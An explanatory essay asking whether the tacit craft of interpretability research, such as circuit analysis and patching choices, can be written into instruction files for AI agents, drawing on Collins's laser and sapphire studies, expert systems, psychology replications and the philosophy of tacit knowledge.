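# Can the Craft of Interpretability Research Be Written Down for AI Agents?

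## What does an interpretability researcher know how to do?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how this produces its behaviour. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers (the network's weights) until the outputs are good, but they don't write the rules the network follows, and nobody knows how the result works. Interpretability researchers analyse the parts of the trained network to find out. They hope to predict how a model will act in untested situations, detect deception that isn't visible in its outputs, and correct faults at their source.

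Interpretability research has published methods and free software, but it also has a craft, the practical skill and judgement with which a researcher chooses, runs and interprets experiments. Researchers call part of this craft "research taste", the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth doing and what a result shows. Papers report little of this craft. The gap matters more now that laboratories give interpretability experiments to AI agents, which work from written instructions and have to get anything the instructions omit from somewhere else or do without it.

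### Activations, features and two ways to interfere

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers in this computation are its activations. A transformer, the architecture behind today's AI assistants, computes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Each component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it, so the final state is a sum with one term for each component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as central to interpretability in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because a researcher can alter one term and see what changes.

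Interpretability researchers often look for features rather than single neurons that each represent one concept. A neuron would represent blue if it were active exactly when the text said "blue" and if changing it moved the output towards or away from blue things, but many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to a recognisable concept, where a direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons. A popular explanation for why neurons respond to several concepts is superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues class this as a hypothesis, and they list cases in which a network's representation of something does not look like a direction at all.

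A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation *h* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

The directions *d* stay fixed, while the weights *z* change with the input, and nearly all of the weights should be zero for any given input. Training minimises the error of the copy plus a penalty, λ times the total size of the weights. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy, so someone has to choose a value. Training does not label the directions, so a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and guesses what they share. The guess can be wrong, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may have no causal role in the network or may be illusions of the method.

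One check is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the network's internal state to test its effect on the output. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, sets beginners an exercise in steering. They collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, average the activations for each set at a middle layer, and subtract the sad average from the happy one. They then add the difference to the activations while the model writes, and have another language model rate the mood of the text. If the ratings rise, the direction has an effect. But a direction that has an effect need not be the only way the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests.

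Activation patching is the other common intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, but replaces one internal value with the value that the same component took on a different input. The effect of the component is *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is a number that measures the behaviour of interest. If *M* does not change, the component probably did not matter for whatever distinguishes the two inputs. This is not certain because of some attention heads described below.

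### One circuit, step by step

A circuit is a small part of a network that performs most of the computation behind one behaviour. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced one in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

The researchers began by choosing a task. GPT-2 small is weak at mathematics, so they needed something simple that it could do in ordinary prose, and they settled on completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model must supply two more digits, and any number above 32 makes sense. They generated 10,000 examples from a template with 120 nouns for things that last, such as wars and pilgrimages.

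GPT-2's tokenizer splits "1732" into "17" and "32", but it keeps frequent years, including every round century, as single tokens. A prompt that made "00" a possible answer after "17" would therefore have tested the model on a sequence that does not occur in normal text, so Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. A researcher could not foresee this problem from the general idea of circuit analysis. They would have to know how the model's text is tokenized, or notice an odd result and ask what caused it.

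Choosing the metric also took some thought. Their main one, probability difference, is the total probability the model gives to years above the start year minus the total it gives to the rest. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score. So they added another metric, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before. The model that always answered "99" would score close to zero on this. GPT-2 small reached 81.7% on probability difference and 6.0% on cutoff sharpness.

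For the contrasting input, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. The noun, the grammar and the century stay the same, but almost any end year is correct. A component that normally makes end years above 32 more likely will, on this input, make years above 01 more likely, and the mistake shows up in the metric.

Hanna and colleagues then patched the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs one at a time, replacing each one's output with its value from the 01 sentence. At first they changed only what the component sent directly to the model's output. This refinement, called path patching, avoids disturbing everything downstream. The MLPs of the last four layers mattered most, together with one attention head. An MLP receives input only from its own position, so something else had to bring the number forward from the "32" earlier in the sentence. They traced the routes into each of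 the four MLPs, starting from the last, and found a handful of attention heads in the middle layers.

To test the circuit, they reversed the experiment and gave 01 sentences to the whole network except along the circuit's paths, which received the real sentences. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the normal score. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model now favoured the wrong years.

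Hanna and colleagues then worked out what the parts do. The heads attend to the start year. When the researchers translated the heads' outputs into vocabulary tokens, the strongest was the start year, so the heads seem to carry "32" to the end of the sentence. Two of the MLPs raise the scores of later years, and the last MLP raises the scores of roughly the next fifty, which seems to limit how long the predicted war can last.

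### From practice to pipeline

Several teams worked in much this way, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the routine in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and patch repeatedly until only the necessary parts remain. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm named ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components, replacing the value that passes along each one with the value from the contrasting input. If the network's predictions change by less than a threshold τ, it deletes the connection. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

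That is a real success, and it is worth being precise about how much of the work it covers.

| Decision | In the greater-than study | With ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Task | End years above a start year | Researcher chooses |
| Metric | Probability difference, cutoff sharpness | Researcher chooses |
| Contrasting input | Start year ends in 01 | Researcher chooses |
| Level of detail | Whole heads and MLPs | Researcher chooses |
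| Patching | By hand, from the output backwards | Algorithm does it |
| Threshold for keeping a part | Judgement from the size of the effects | Researcher sets τ |
| Role of each part | Attention patterns, outputs as vocabulary | Researcher works it out |
| When to stop | Researchers' judgement | Researcher decides |

The choices left to the researcher affect the results. Conmy and colleagues found that their methods were very sensitive to the choice of contrasting data. On two toy networks built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did badly when it replaced internal values with those from contrasting inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Relying on a single metric can also leave out parts of a circuit, because a method that rewards right answers tends to discard components that work against them. The circuits used as the answer key came from researchers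 who had reported gaps in their own understanding.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) shows how much thought can go into choosing how to switch off a model component. The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. One begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues first tried setting a component's output to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the output's average value. Substituting an average over sentences of the same kind would still have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is the clue the model uses. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, and only within the same sentence template, so that the grammar stayed constant.

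"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The researchers designed separate experiments for separate hypotheses. For instance, they suspected that certain heads copy whichever name they attend to. To check, they skipped the attention step, put a name directly through the part of the head that writes its output, and looked for the same name among the five highest-scoring tokens. It appeared more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found backup heads, which no routine had prepared them for. These heads do nothing for the task under normal conditions but take it over when the usual heads are disabled, so a backup head looks irrelevant when it is patched alone.

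By 2025 the routine was standard enough to serve as a case study in codification, or turning a practice into explicit instructions that someone else can follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's laboratories, describes the routine as a pipeline. The researcher defines a task, divides the network into parts, separates the relevant parts from the rest, repeatedly describes and tests them, and validates the whole. Validation also has fixed criteria by now: the circuit should behave like the full network, include everything that matters and contain nothing superfluous.

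The loop of describing and testing is harder to write down as a procedure. Sharkey and colleagues call it "less formulaic" than the steps before it. Researchers make a guess from intuition, design an experiment to test it, and repeat until they are satisfied. Papers usually report only the final description, so the published record has the least detail on the step that requires the most judgement. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write the craft down, and for a language model to the extent that it learned interpretability from papers.

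Language models now write descriptions of features from the passages that activate them, and other models score each description by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Methods newer than ACDC estimate the importance of every connection from two runs of the network and one backward pass, whereas ACDC needs a run for each connection. Sharkey and colleagues nonetheless judged that automating the existing pipeline from end to end would not produce satisfactory explanations, partly because the pipeline itself has faults. Researchers have picked tasks that are easy to define and study, which makes the method look more general than it is. A circuit that matches the network on average can also describe individual examples poorly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. An automated pipeline can apply a threshold,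 but someone has to decide whether 70% is enough to count as an explanation.

### The rest of the craft

A researcher also has to decide whether to do a circuit analysis in the first place. Nanda's advice to newcomers, last revised in September 2025, is mostly about such decisions. He recommends spending at most a month on the basic techniques, then starting research with throwaway projects of one to five days. He divides research into four phases: finding an idea, exploring until there is something definite to test, testing it, and writing it up. In his experience, exploration often takes more than half of a project, and for much of that time the researcher has no plan, which beginners tend to take as a sign that they are doing it wrong.

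He sorts the skills by how long one waits to find out whether one did well:

- Writing, running and debugging an experiment: minutes to hours.
- Understanding the field's concepts, and exploring without getting stuck: days.
- Choosing the next experiment, and knowing when to drop a direction: weeks.
- Having good research ideas, which he regards as the core of research taste: months.

People learn from feedback, so they learn skills with slow feedback later. The division between fast and slow skills is rougher than the list suggests. Researchers get fast feedback on reading the result of one experiment, but slow feedback on noticing that a result doesn't support the claim it appears to support, or on catching a subtle bug such as one caused by a tokeniser.

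Some of Nanda's advice is already in the form of rules. He tells researchers to stop and think of alternatives before an experiment that will take over half an hour, to try another approach after two hours without learning anything, and to consider giving up the project after two days. One could paste these rules into a set of instructions unchanged. He has much less to offer on designing experiments. He calls it a deep skill, says he is not sure how to teach it except through experience, and suggests looking closely at what made the experiments in admired papers clever. For developing taste, he recommends something close to apprenticeship, in which researchers write down what they think their mentor will say before each meeting, compare it with what the mentor does say, and ask about every mismatch. He adds that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they are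 able to doubt a bad one.

All this is one supervisor's experience, which he himself calls opinionated. He no longer thinks that finding a circuit like the two above is enough for a good project, and now wants the circuit to reveal something deeper about the model. His standard for a worthwhile result changed within about three years, so a written account of taste would need to be updated as standards change.

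Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), a short note by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, is about something narrower, which is what to trust. Most scientists train in mature fields, where people know what the standard measurements mean. Interpretability has no such measurements yet, and Olah and Jermyn think that habits from mature fields can do harm there. They say papers often define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it with great rigour. The claim is the weak point, and error bars don't test it. When their own group was working on a variant of the dictionary-learning method behind SAEs, the summary statistics looked very promising, and the group saw that they were misleading only after inspecting the features themselves.

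Olah and Jermyn connect this with the range of possible explanations. A physicist testing one theory of gravity against another can look for a single number on which the two differ. A physicist in the 1800s who wondered why the Sun shines could not have listed the right answer, because nuclear physics did not exist yet. Olah and Jermyn consider interpretability closer to the second situation, where a single number gives too little information and looking at a lot of raw data helps more.

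They concede that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself by looking. They propose a safeguard called the "signal of structure", a pattern so intricate that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Robert Hooke needed no significance test when he saw cells through a microscope, because a lens flare does not look like cells. The safeguard fails when the structure may have come from elsewhere. For example, some methods for showing which parts of a picture an image classifier relies on produce detailed maps, but most of the detail comes from the picture, not the classifier. The principle can be written in one sentence, but applying it requires a good idea of everything else that could have produced the pattern. It is much less clear how fully those alternatives could be listed in advance.

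### Giving the work to an agent

An agent is an AI model that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a code notebook. Asked about activation patching, a chatbot explains it. An agent can write the patching code, run it, read the output and decide what to run next. An instruction file is a text that the agent loads before or during its work. Two common kinds have conventional names: AGENTS.md usually holds standing instructions for a whole project, and SKILL.md describes how to do one type of task, which is why people also call such a file a skill. It consists of ordinary prose, and anyone can write one. Here is an invented example for circuit analysis:

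To find a circuit, a researcher writes 500 prompts that show the behaviour and a contrasting prompt for each. They choose a metric for the behaviour and check that the full model scores well on it. They then patch each head and MLP in turn with its value from the contrasting prompt, and keep every component that shifts the metric by more than 2%. Next, they run the kept components alone, and lower the threshold if these recover less than 80% of the score. Finally, they describe what each component does and test each description with a new experiment.

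A capable agent could follow this file and would probably come back with a circuit. But it would miss the backup heads that Wang and colleagues described, because it would patch components one at a time (line 3) and discard any that seem idle (line 4). The file also doesn't mention years that are encoded as a single token. Both omissions are easy to fix with another line, now that somebody has run into the problem and understood it. Line 1 is harder to fix because it calls for a contrasting prompt, and the reasoning that led to three unrelated names within one template was specific to that task. Line 6 compresses the whole loop of guessing and testing into a dozen words. The file also has no step for deciding whether the behaviour deserves a circuit analysis.

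A longer file could say more about each of these. What would it still leave out?

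## What happened when scientists tried to pass on skills in writing?

Sociologists were studying whether physicists could learn skills from written instructions more than fifty years before anyone wrote a SKILL.md. The best-known study began as Harry Collins's master's dissertation at the University of Essex. In 1971 he visited British laboratories that were copying a new kind of laser and asked how each had learned to build it. In *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he reported that nobody he had spoken to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone.

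### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In the late 1960s, physicists wanted to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure. But at higher pressures the electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of exciting the gas evenly. Nobody had announced a gas laser that ran above about half an atmosphere until early 1970, when a Canadian defence laboratory presented one that ran at full atmospheric pressure. It sent the current across the tube rather than along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. It became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". The laboratory had run its first version in 1968, but the work was secret for two years.

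This machine was not hard to build for someone who knew how. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a person who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, two run by the government and five in universities. He found them by asking each one for the names of others. To check whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He interviewed the scientists at length and toured their laboratories, and later interviewed the North American groups from which the technique had reached Britain.

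He also needed to know whose laser worked. This was easy to see, because a working TEA laser produces an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Few fields have such a clear test. When he turned to gravitational-wave detectors, the physicists were still arguing over what a working detector would show.

*New Scientist* ran a note about the laser in January 1970, and a technical article followed in June. About thirteen papers a quarter then cited that article, and there were also preprints and internal reports. Several groups tried to build the laser from such sources and failed. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody had moved to another laboratory for a time. Even a visit was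 often not enough, and the visitors had to go back or telephone after their first attempt failed.

Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser of its own. Scientists told Collins of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. In an interview decades later, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins called this a very clean result and said he had been lucky to get it.

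### What the papers left out

One missing detail was the length of a wire. A circuit diagram for the laser shows a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor is heavy, so anyone working from the diagram would naturally stand it on the bench and run a long lead up to the electrode. But a long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser then does not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. According to Collins in Physics Today, the others built something that looked like a laser but did not work. The diagram was correct, but the length of a line in a circuit diagram has no meaning, so this type of drawing could not have shown that the lead had to be short.

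The electrodes posed the opposite problem. The source laboratory had passed on equations for the electrodes' curved surface and given the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both groups' lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

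The inventors could not have sorted the important details from the unimportant ones either, because they did not know why their laser worked. One scientist told Collins that he had four theories that contradicted each other. A member of the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. He said that only previous experience had enabled him to see it.

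Scientists left out some details deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what one publishes is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. British universities saw each other as competitors. They let visitors look around and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask could miss important details.

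Collins concluded from the laser study that every type of knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. The study is weak evidence for that, because any author who knew that it mattered could have written "Mount the capacitor right next to the top electrode." The study does show that the papers people had were not enough, but those papers were a poor test of what writing can convey. Collins himself thought the early ones did little more than claim priority, although in 2021 he remembered the journals as having very good information. He also conceded that he had probably picked an unusually suitable case, a new experimental field whose tricks nobody had learned as a student.

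Collins describes a fairer test in a footnote. A later article gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. Members of an American laboratory set out to follow it, but first they telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins wrote the footnote, he did not yet know how the attempt would end.

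### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The second case concerns a measurement. A crystal rings when something sets it vibrating, and the amplitude of the vibration dies away as

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ e^(−π*ft*/*Q*)

where *f* is the frequency and *Q* is the quality factor. A high *Q* means a slow decay. The crystals in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so with a *Q* of 400 million the amplitude takes some 37 minutes to halve, and with a *Q* of 50 million it takes less than five. Physicists wanted a material with a very high *Q* for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, because its vibrations would add less noise to the signal.

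A group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had been reporting quality factors (Q) of up to 400 million for sapphire for about 20 years. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows the Glasgow team. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, while others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals from military work. The experiment could not easily settle the matter, because nearly every mistake lowers the result. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and energy can leak away through the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, so a low reading may come from a poor crystal or a poor suspension.

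In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and then a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high *Q* on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, but their best *Q* was 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in paranormal research people would take such a sequence almost as disproof. The Glasgow team went on believing the Russians because they had seen how Checkhov worked. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after another week they measured a *Q* above 100 million.

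By then they were doing many things differently:

| Part of the experiment | Glasgow before the visits | Checkhov's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out air before a run | About two and a half hours | Half as long, except for final runs |
| Length of the suspension | Similar to that in a full-size detector | As short as possible |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Pork fat, or grease from human skin |
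| When to believe a value | After several runs agreed | After days of small changes |

A thread has its own vibration frequencies, and it drains energy from the crystal if one of them is close to the crystal's. A short thread's frequencies are further apart, so this happens less often. Shorter pumping made each run slightly less accurate but left time for more runs. Tungsten wire could give even better values than silk, but the Glasgow leader thought the clamping was less critical with silk because it gives a little in the clamp.

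The grease was the hardest to specify. The crystal wobbles if there is too much, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team adopted the behind-the-ear method, found that only some of them had the right skin, and began to record in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used. One of them told Collins that he could judge the amount from the band it left on the crystal, but he could not say how much was right.

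Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, states that a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal is important, and it names pork fat. It also has a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But the sentence about the film doesn't give the amount of fat, and readers could easily take the drawing as schematic, so they could not tell how much depended on these details.

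The Glasgow leader said the main thing they had learned was patience. Before the visits, a morning of runs that all gave the same value would have tempted them to accept it. They had to learn how hard the measurement was, and that it stayed hard after the first success. Collins compares this with learning to ride a bicycle. Anyone who thought it took a minute to learn would fall off a few times and conclude that nobody could do it. Neel Nanda's rule is that an interpretability researcher should consider dropping a project after two days without learning anything. This is probably sound for most projects but would be bad advice for an experiment like this one, and a researcher who has only the rule cannot tell which kind of project they are working on.

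Collins thought papers could easily help with this by reporting what he called a "second order measure of skill", a rough figure for how difficult the procedure was and still is. In his invented example, the experimenters write that their first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and that a new sample now takes around seven two-hour runs, with a range from one to 13. He admitted that this would look like weakness under the present conventions. He did not test the idea, but an instruction file could easily include the same kind of figure, so that an agent told the last successful attempt took 40 runs would have some reason not to stop at five.

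It is less certain how much of the 20-year delay came from unwritten skill. Collins attributes only "at least some" of it to that, and the Cold War and the poverty of Russian science had also kept the two communities apart. A visit was also not strictly necessary, since in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently, with a tungsten wire. Still, the visits seem to have transferred a real skill, because a member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present.

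### Asking experts for their rules

The physicists in both cases were writing for colleagues, mainly to report a result. The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s instead wanted to write down what a specialist knew in enough detail for a computer to use it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define these systems as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area to solving problems, and add that they often succeeded because the area was narrow.

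The knowledge usually took the form of if-then rules, and sometimes these put part of a practical skill into words well enough for a machine to use it. A program named PUFF interpreted tests of lung function with 55 rules. Its builders had drawn them out of a specialist in lung physiology, and no medical textbook contained them. *Advanced Information Systems* describes a 1974 system in which researchers turned rules that people had stated in words directly into a program that controlled a small steam engine. One rule was that if the pressure is far too high and not already falling fast, the controller should cut the heat by a large amount.

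More often, getting the rules from specialists was the slow part. The interviewer, called a knowledge engineer, had to learn a good deal of the specialist's job before asking sensible questions. Specialists often found it difficult or impossible to explain how they reasoned. The difficulty varied a lot with the expert and the subject, and some developers reported only modest difficulty for certain business tasks. But expectations far exceeded results by the time Bobrow and colleagues compared those expectations with actual cases and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

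Collins and colleagues at the University of Bath built CRYSTAL, an expert system for teaching people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals, and Collins described the work in his book *Artificial Experts* (1990). An expert system relies on what experts can say about their knowledge. According to Ennals's review of the book in *Book Reviews*, Collins thought that what experts cannot say causes insoluble problems only if non-experts are meant to use the system. Ennals observes that this conclusion would be awkward for companies that sold expert systems.

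If Collins is right, the value of written rules depends on who reads them. A language model can fill many of the gaps in a set of rules because it has read a great deal of what specialists have written, whereas the computers of the 1980s could fill none. The instruction "choose a metric for the behaviour" would have been useless to an expert system, but an agent will at least propose something reasonable. Written instructions are therefore much more useful to agents than to any earlier machine. But like the laboratories that had read every paper on the TEA laser, agents may have learned the field mainly from its publications.

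### Instructions written for strangers

Psychology offers a fairer test of whether skills can be passed on in writing. After several prominent results failed to replicate in the early 2010s, many psychologists began to publish their materials, data and code so that strangers could repeat their work. For *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed 16 replication studies in the Netherlands, interviewing all 16 project leaders and about 20 other researchers and observing the work in six of the projects. Much of what these replicators needed was software, questionnaires and analysis methods, so their work is closer to interpretability research than building lasers or hanging crystals on greased thread is.

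The replicators expected an easy job. One said they would just follow the original procedure, and another thought she only had to transfer the tasks to a newer version of the software. But they found the instructions ambiguous. "Every time I read it, I read something different," one said of the original protocol. Many had to ask the original authors what they had done. A researcher repeating a brain-scanning study called the original paper a good report with a lot of detail, but said her team could not have replicated the analysis at all without talking to its authors. The analysis was done on a computer, with no apparatus to adjust by hand. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and Rietzschel, in *Informal Laboratory Practices in Psychology*, make the related point that method sections vary in how specific they are and may leave out decisions that a replicator needs.

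The replicators knew about the problem and tried to solve it by writing detailed protocols, keeping logbooks and putting everything online, but this helped only partly. A laboratory manager who worked on several large replications told Brenninkmeijer and colleagues that he still had to ask the people who wrote these new protocols for clarification, and in one case his team went through the text with them in a video call. One replicator wondered who would ever read all the material she was preparing. Another had her students try to repeat some of her own earlier studies, and they usually could not.

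Some skills passed from person to person, as they had in Glasgow. One experiment required the experimenter to stress participants by being strict and cold. A new assistant learned this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants first so that they knew how it felt. Another assistant, learning to use an eye tracker, was advised to practise on a roommate until she had a feeling for it, and was given three telephone numbers to call if that didn't work.

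This evidence comes from interviews in one country's funding programme, and nobody compared teams that could reach the original authors with teams that could not. A team that can send an email has little reason to work out an ambiguous sentence alone, so the evidence probably overstates how often contact was necessary. It still suggests that people writing carefully for strangers leave questions unanswered, even when they try to be complete and have nothing to hide.

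Unlike Collins's physicists, the replicators tried to write down how they would judge the result before they had it. In a pre-registration, researchers state in advance what they will do and what will count as success. This was partly meant to avoid a later quarrel over whether the effect was absent or the replication was incompetent, the circular argument that Collins called the experimenter's regress. Much of the argument happened earlier instead. In one project, the original study had reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted, and the team had to decide how low the figure could fall before they would call the replication a failure. One member proposed 75%, others objected that this was arbitrary, and one of them suggested 50%. The team settled on 75%, largely because they thought reviewers might find 50% too lenient.

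Criteria fixed in advance did not always settle whether an effect had replicated. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues describe a study run in several laboratories, where the effect met the registered criteria for replication in most but not all of them. Some team members came to think the criteria were too strict or incomplete, because they covered only the final part of the experiment. Participants had behaved much alike throughout, and to these members the replication looked like a success in every laboratory. A colleague answered that they had to follow what they had registered. The team agreed on the data but still debated at length how to phrase the conclusion.

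## Which kinds of unwritten knowledge can be put into words?

The Dutch replicators wrote careful protocols, and their readers still had questions. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that no set of instructions can contain everything a person needs to follow it. If they were right, longer protocols might have helped but would still have been incomplete. Even a very long SKILL.md would also leave something out, and its author would want to know what was missing.

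### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having stated it, whether or not they could state it. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out among a million others without being able to say how. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) also recounts his example of the Identikit, a police kit with which a witness assembles a likeness from drawings of noses, mouths and hairlines. The witness can convey the face this way, but only by recognizing when a drawn nose matches the remembered one, and cannot explain how they recognize the match.

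Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that Polanyi's claim is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody will ever put the knowledge into words, or only that nobody can put all of it into words at once. Polanyi's remarks on cycling show that the first reading is too strong for some skills. Cyclists don't know how they keep their balance, but Polanyi could state a rule for it. A cyclist who is tipping over by an angle α should steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius is

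*r* ∝ *v*²/α

where *v* is the speed. A faster cyclist needs a wider curve, and one who is tipping further needs a tighter curve. Nobody can ride a bicycle by working this out, but Collins remarked that a robot with much faster reactions might. So a rule can be useless to one reader and useful to another. It would be pointless to tell a researcher to read 200 passages for each of 10,000 features before labelling them, but an agent could do it.

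Thornton objects that Collins has changed the subject, because a robot's success is no evidence of how a human cyclist knows how to ride. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of human knowledge, but it matters less to someone writing an instruction file, who needs to specify a task for a machine and does not have to reproduce a researcher's thinking.

Polanyi also thought that a researcher needs some tacit sense of the solution even to see that there is a problem. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, replied that nothing tacit is necessary. He argued that a problem is well posed once there is a test for recognising a solution and a procedure for generating candidates, guided by rules of thumb that people can state. Chuma and colleagues see AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding mathematical proofs, as a large-scale version of Simon's reply, in which a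 trained network proposes steps and an exact checker accepts or rejects the result. But what the network has learned about where to search is stored in its weights, and nobody has put it into words. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test doesn't remove the tacit knowledge but moves it, in this case into the network. Interpretability fits Simon's account less well because it has no exact checker for explanations.

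### Rules for applying rules

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued more generally against the idea that acting intelligently means thinking of a rule first and then acting on it. People can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If doing so well required another rule, applying that one well would require a third, and so on forever. At some point a person has to act well without consulting a rule.

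The invented file for circuit analysis has this problem where it calls for a contrasting prompt. An added line could specify that the contrast should change only the information of interest, but the agent would then have to decide what "only" covers. Another line could require the grammar to stay constant, but the agent would still have to decide whether two sentences with different word order have the same grammar. Each line makes some mistakes less likely, but the agent always has to judge how the last one applies.

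Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point with an arithmetic example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way as before. Any finite set of examples, or any explanation in words, allows a continuation that the teacher did not intend. Wittgenstein still thought that people can follow rules, and can do so without interpreting them, because they have been trained in a shared practice, just as people follow a signpost because there is a custom of following signposts.

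Both arguments show that a set of instructions depends on an ability in its reader, but not how often readers go wrong. Hardly anyone continues the series as Wittgenstein's pupil does, and a language model trained on human writing won't either. Misreadings are more likely where a practice is too new to have a settled custom. Unlike "add two", the instruction "use a comparable control" has no settled custom yet in much of interpretability. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, adds that human rule-following often involves breaking the rule. For instance, a good researcher will sometimes ignore Nanda's two-day limit.

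For about half a century most philosophers accepted some version of Ryle's view that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* calls this position anti-intellectualism. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against it, holding that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact, namely that a certain way of riding is a way for them to do it.

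They also argued that Ryle's regress never starts. It needs two premises:

1. Whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it.
2. Whenever people use knowledge of a fact, they contemplate that fact.

The first premise is plausible only for things people do intentionally, since digesting a meal, for example, doesn't require knowing how. The regress therefore works only if contemplating a fact is also intentional, and usually it isn't. People who turn a doorknob use their knowledge that this opens the door, but they don't set out to think about it. The seminar notes *Stanley and Williamson* summarise the reply as showing that no consistent reading of the two premises produces a regress.

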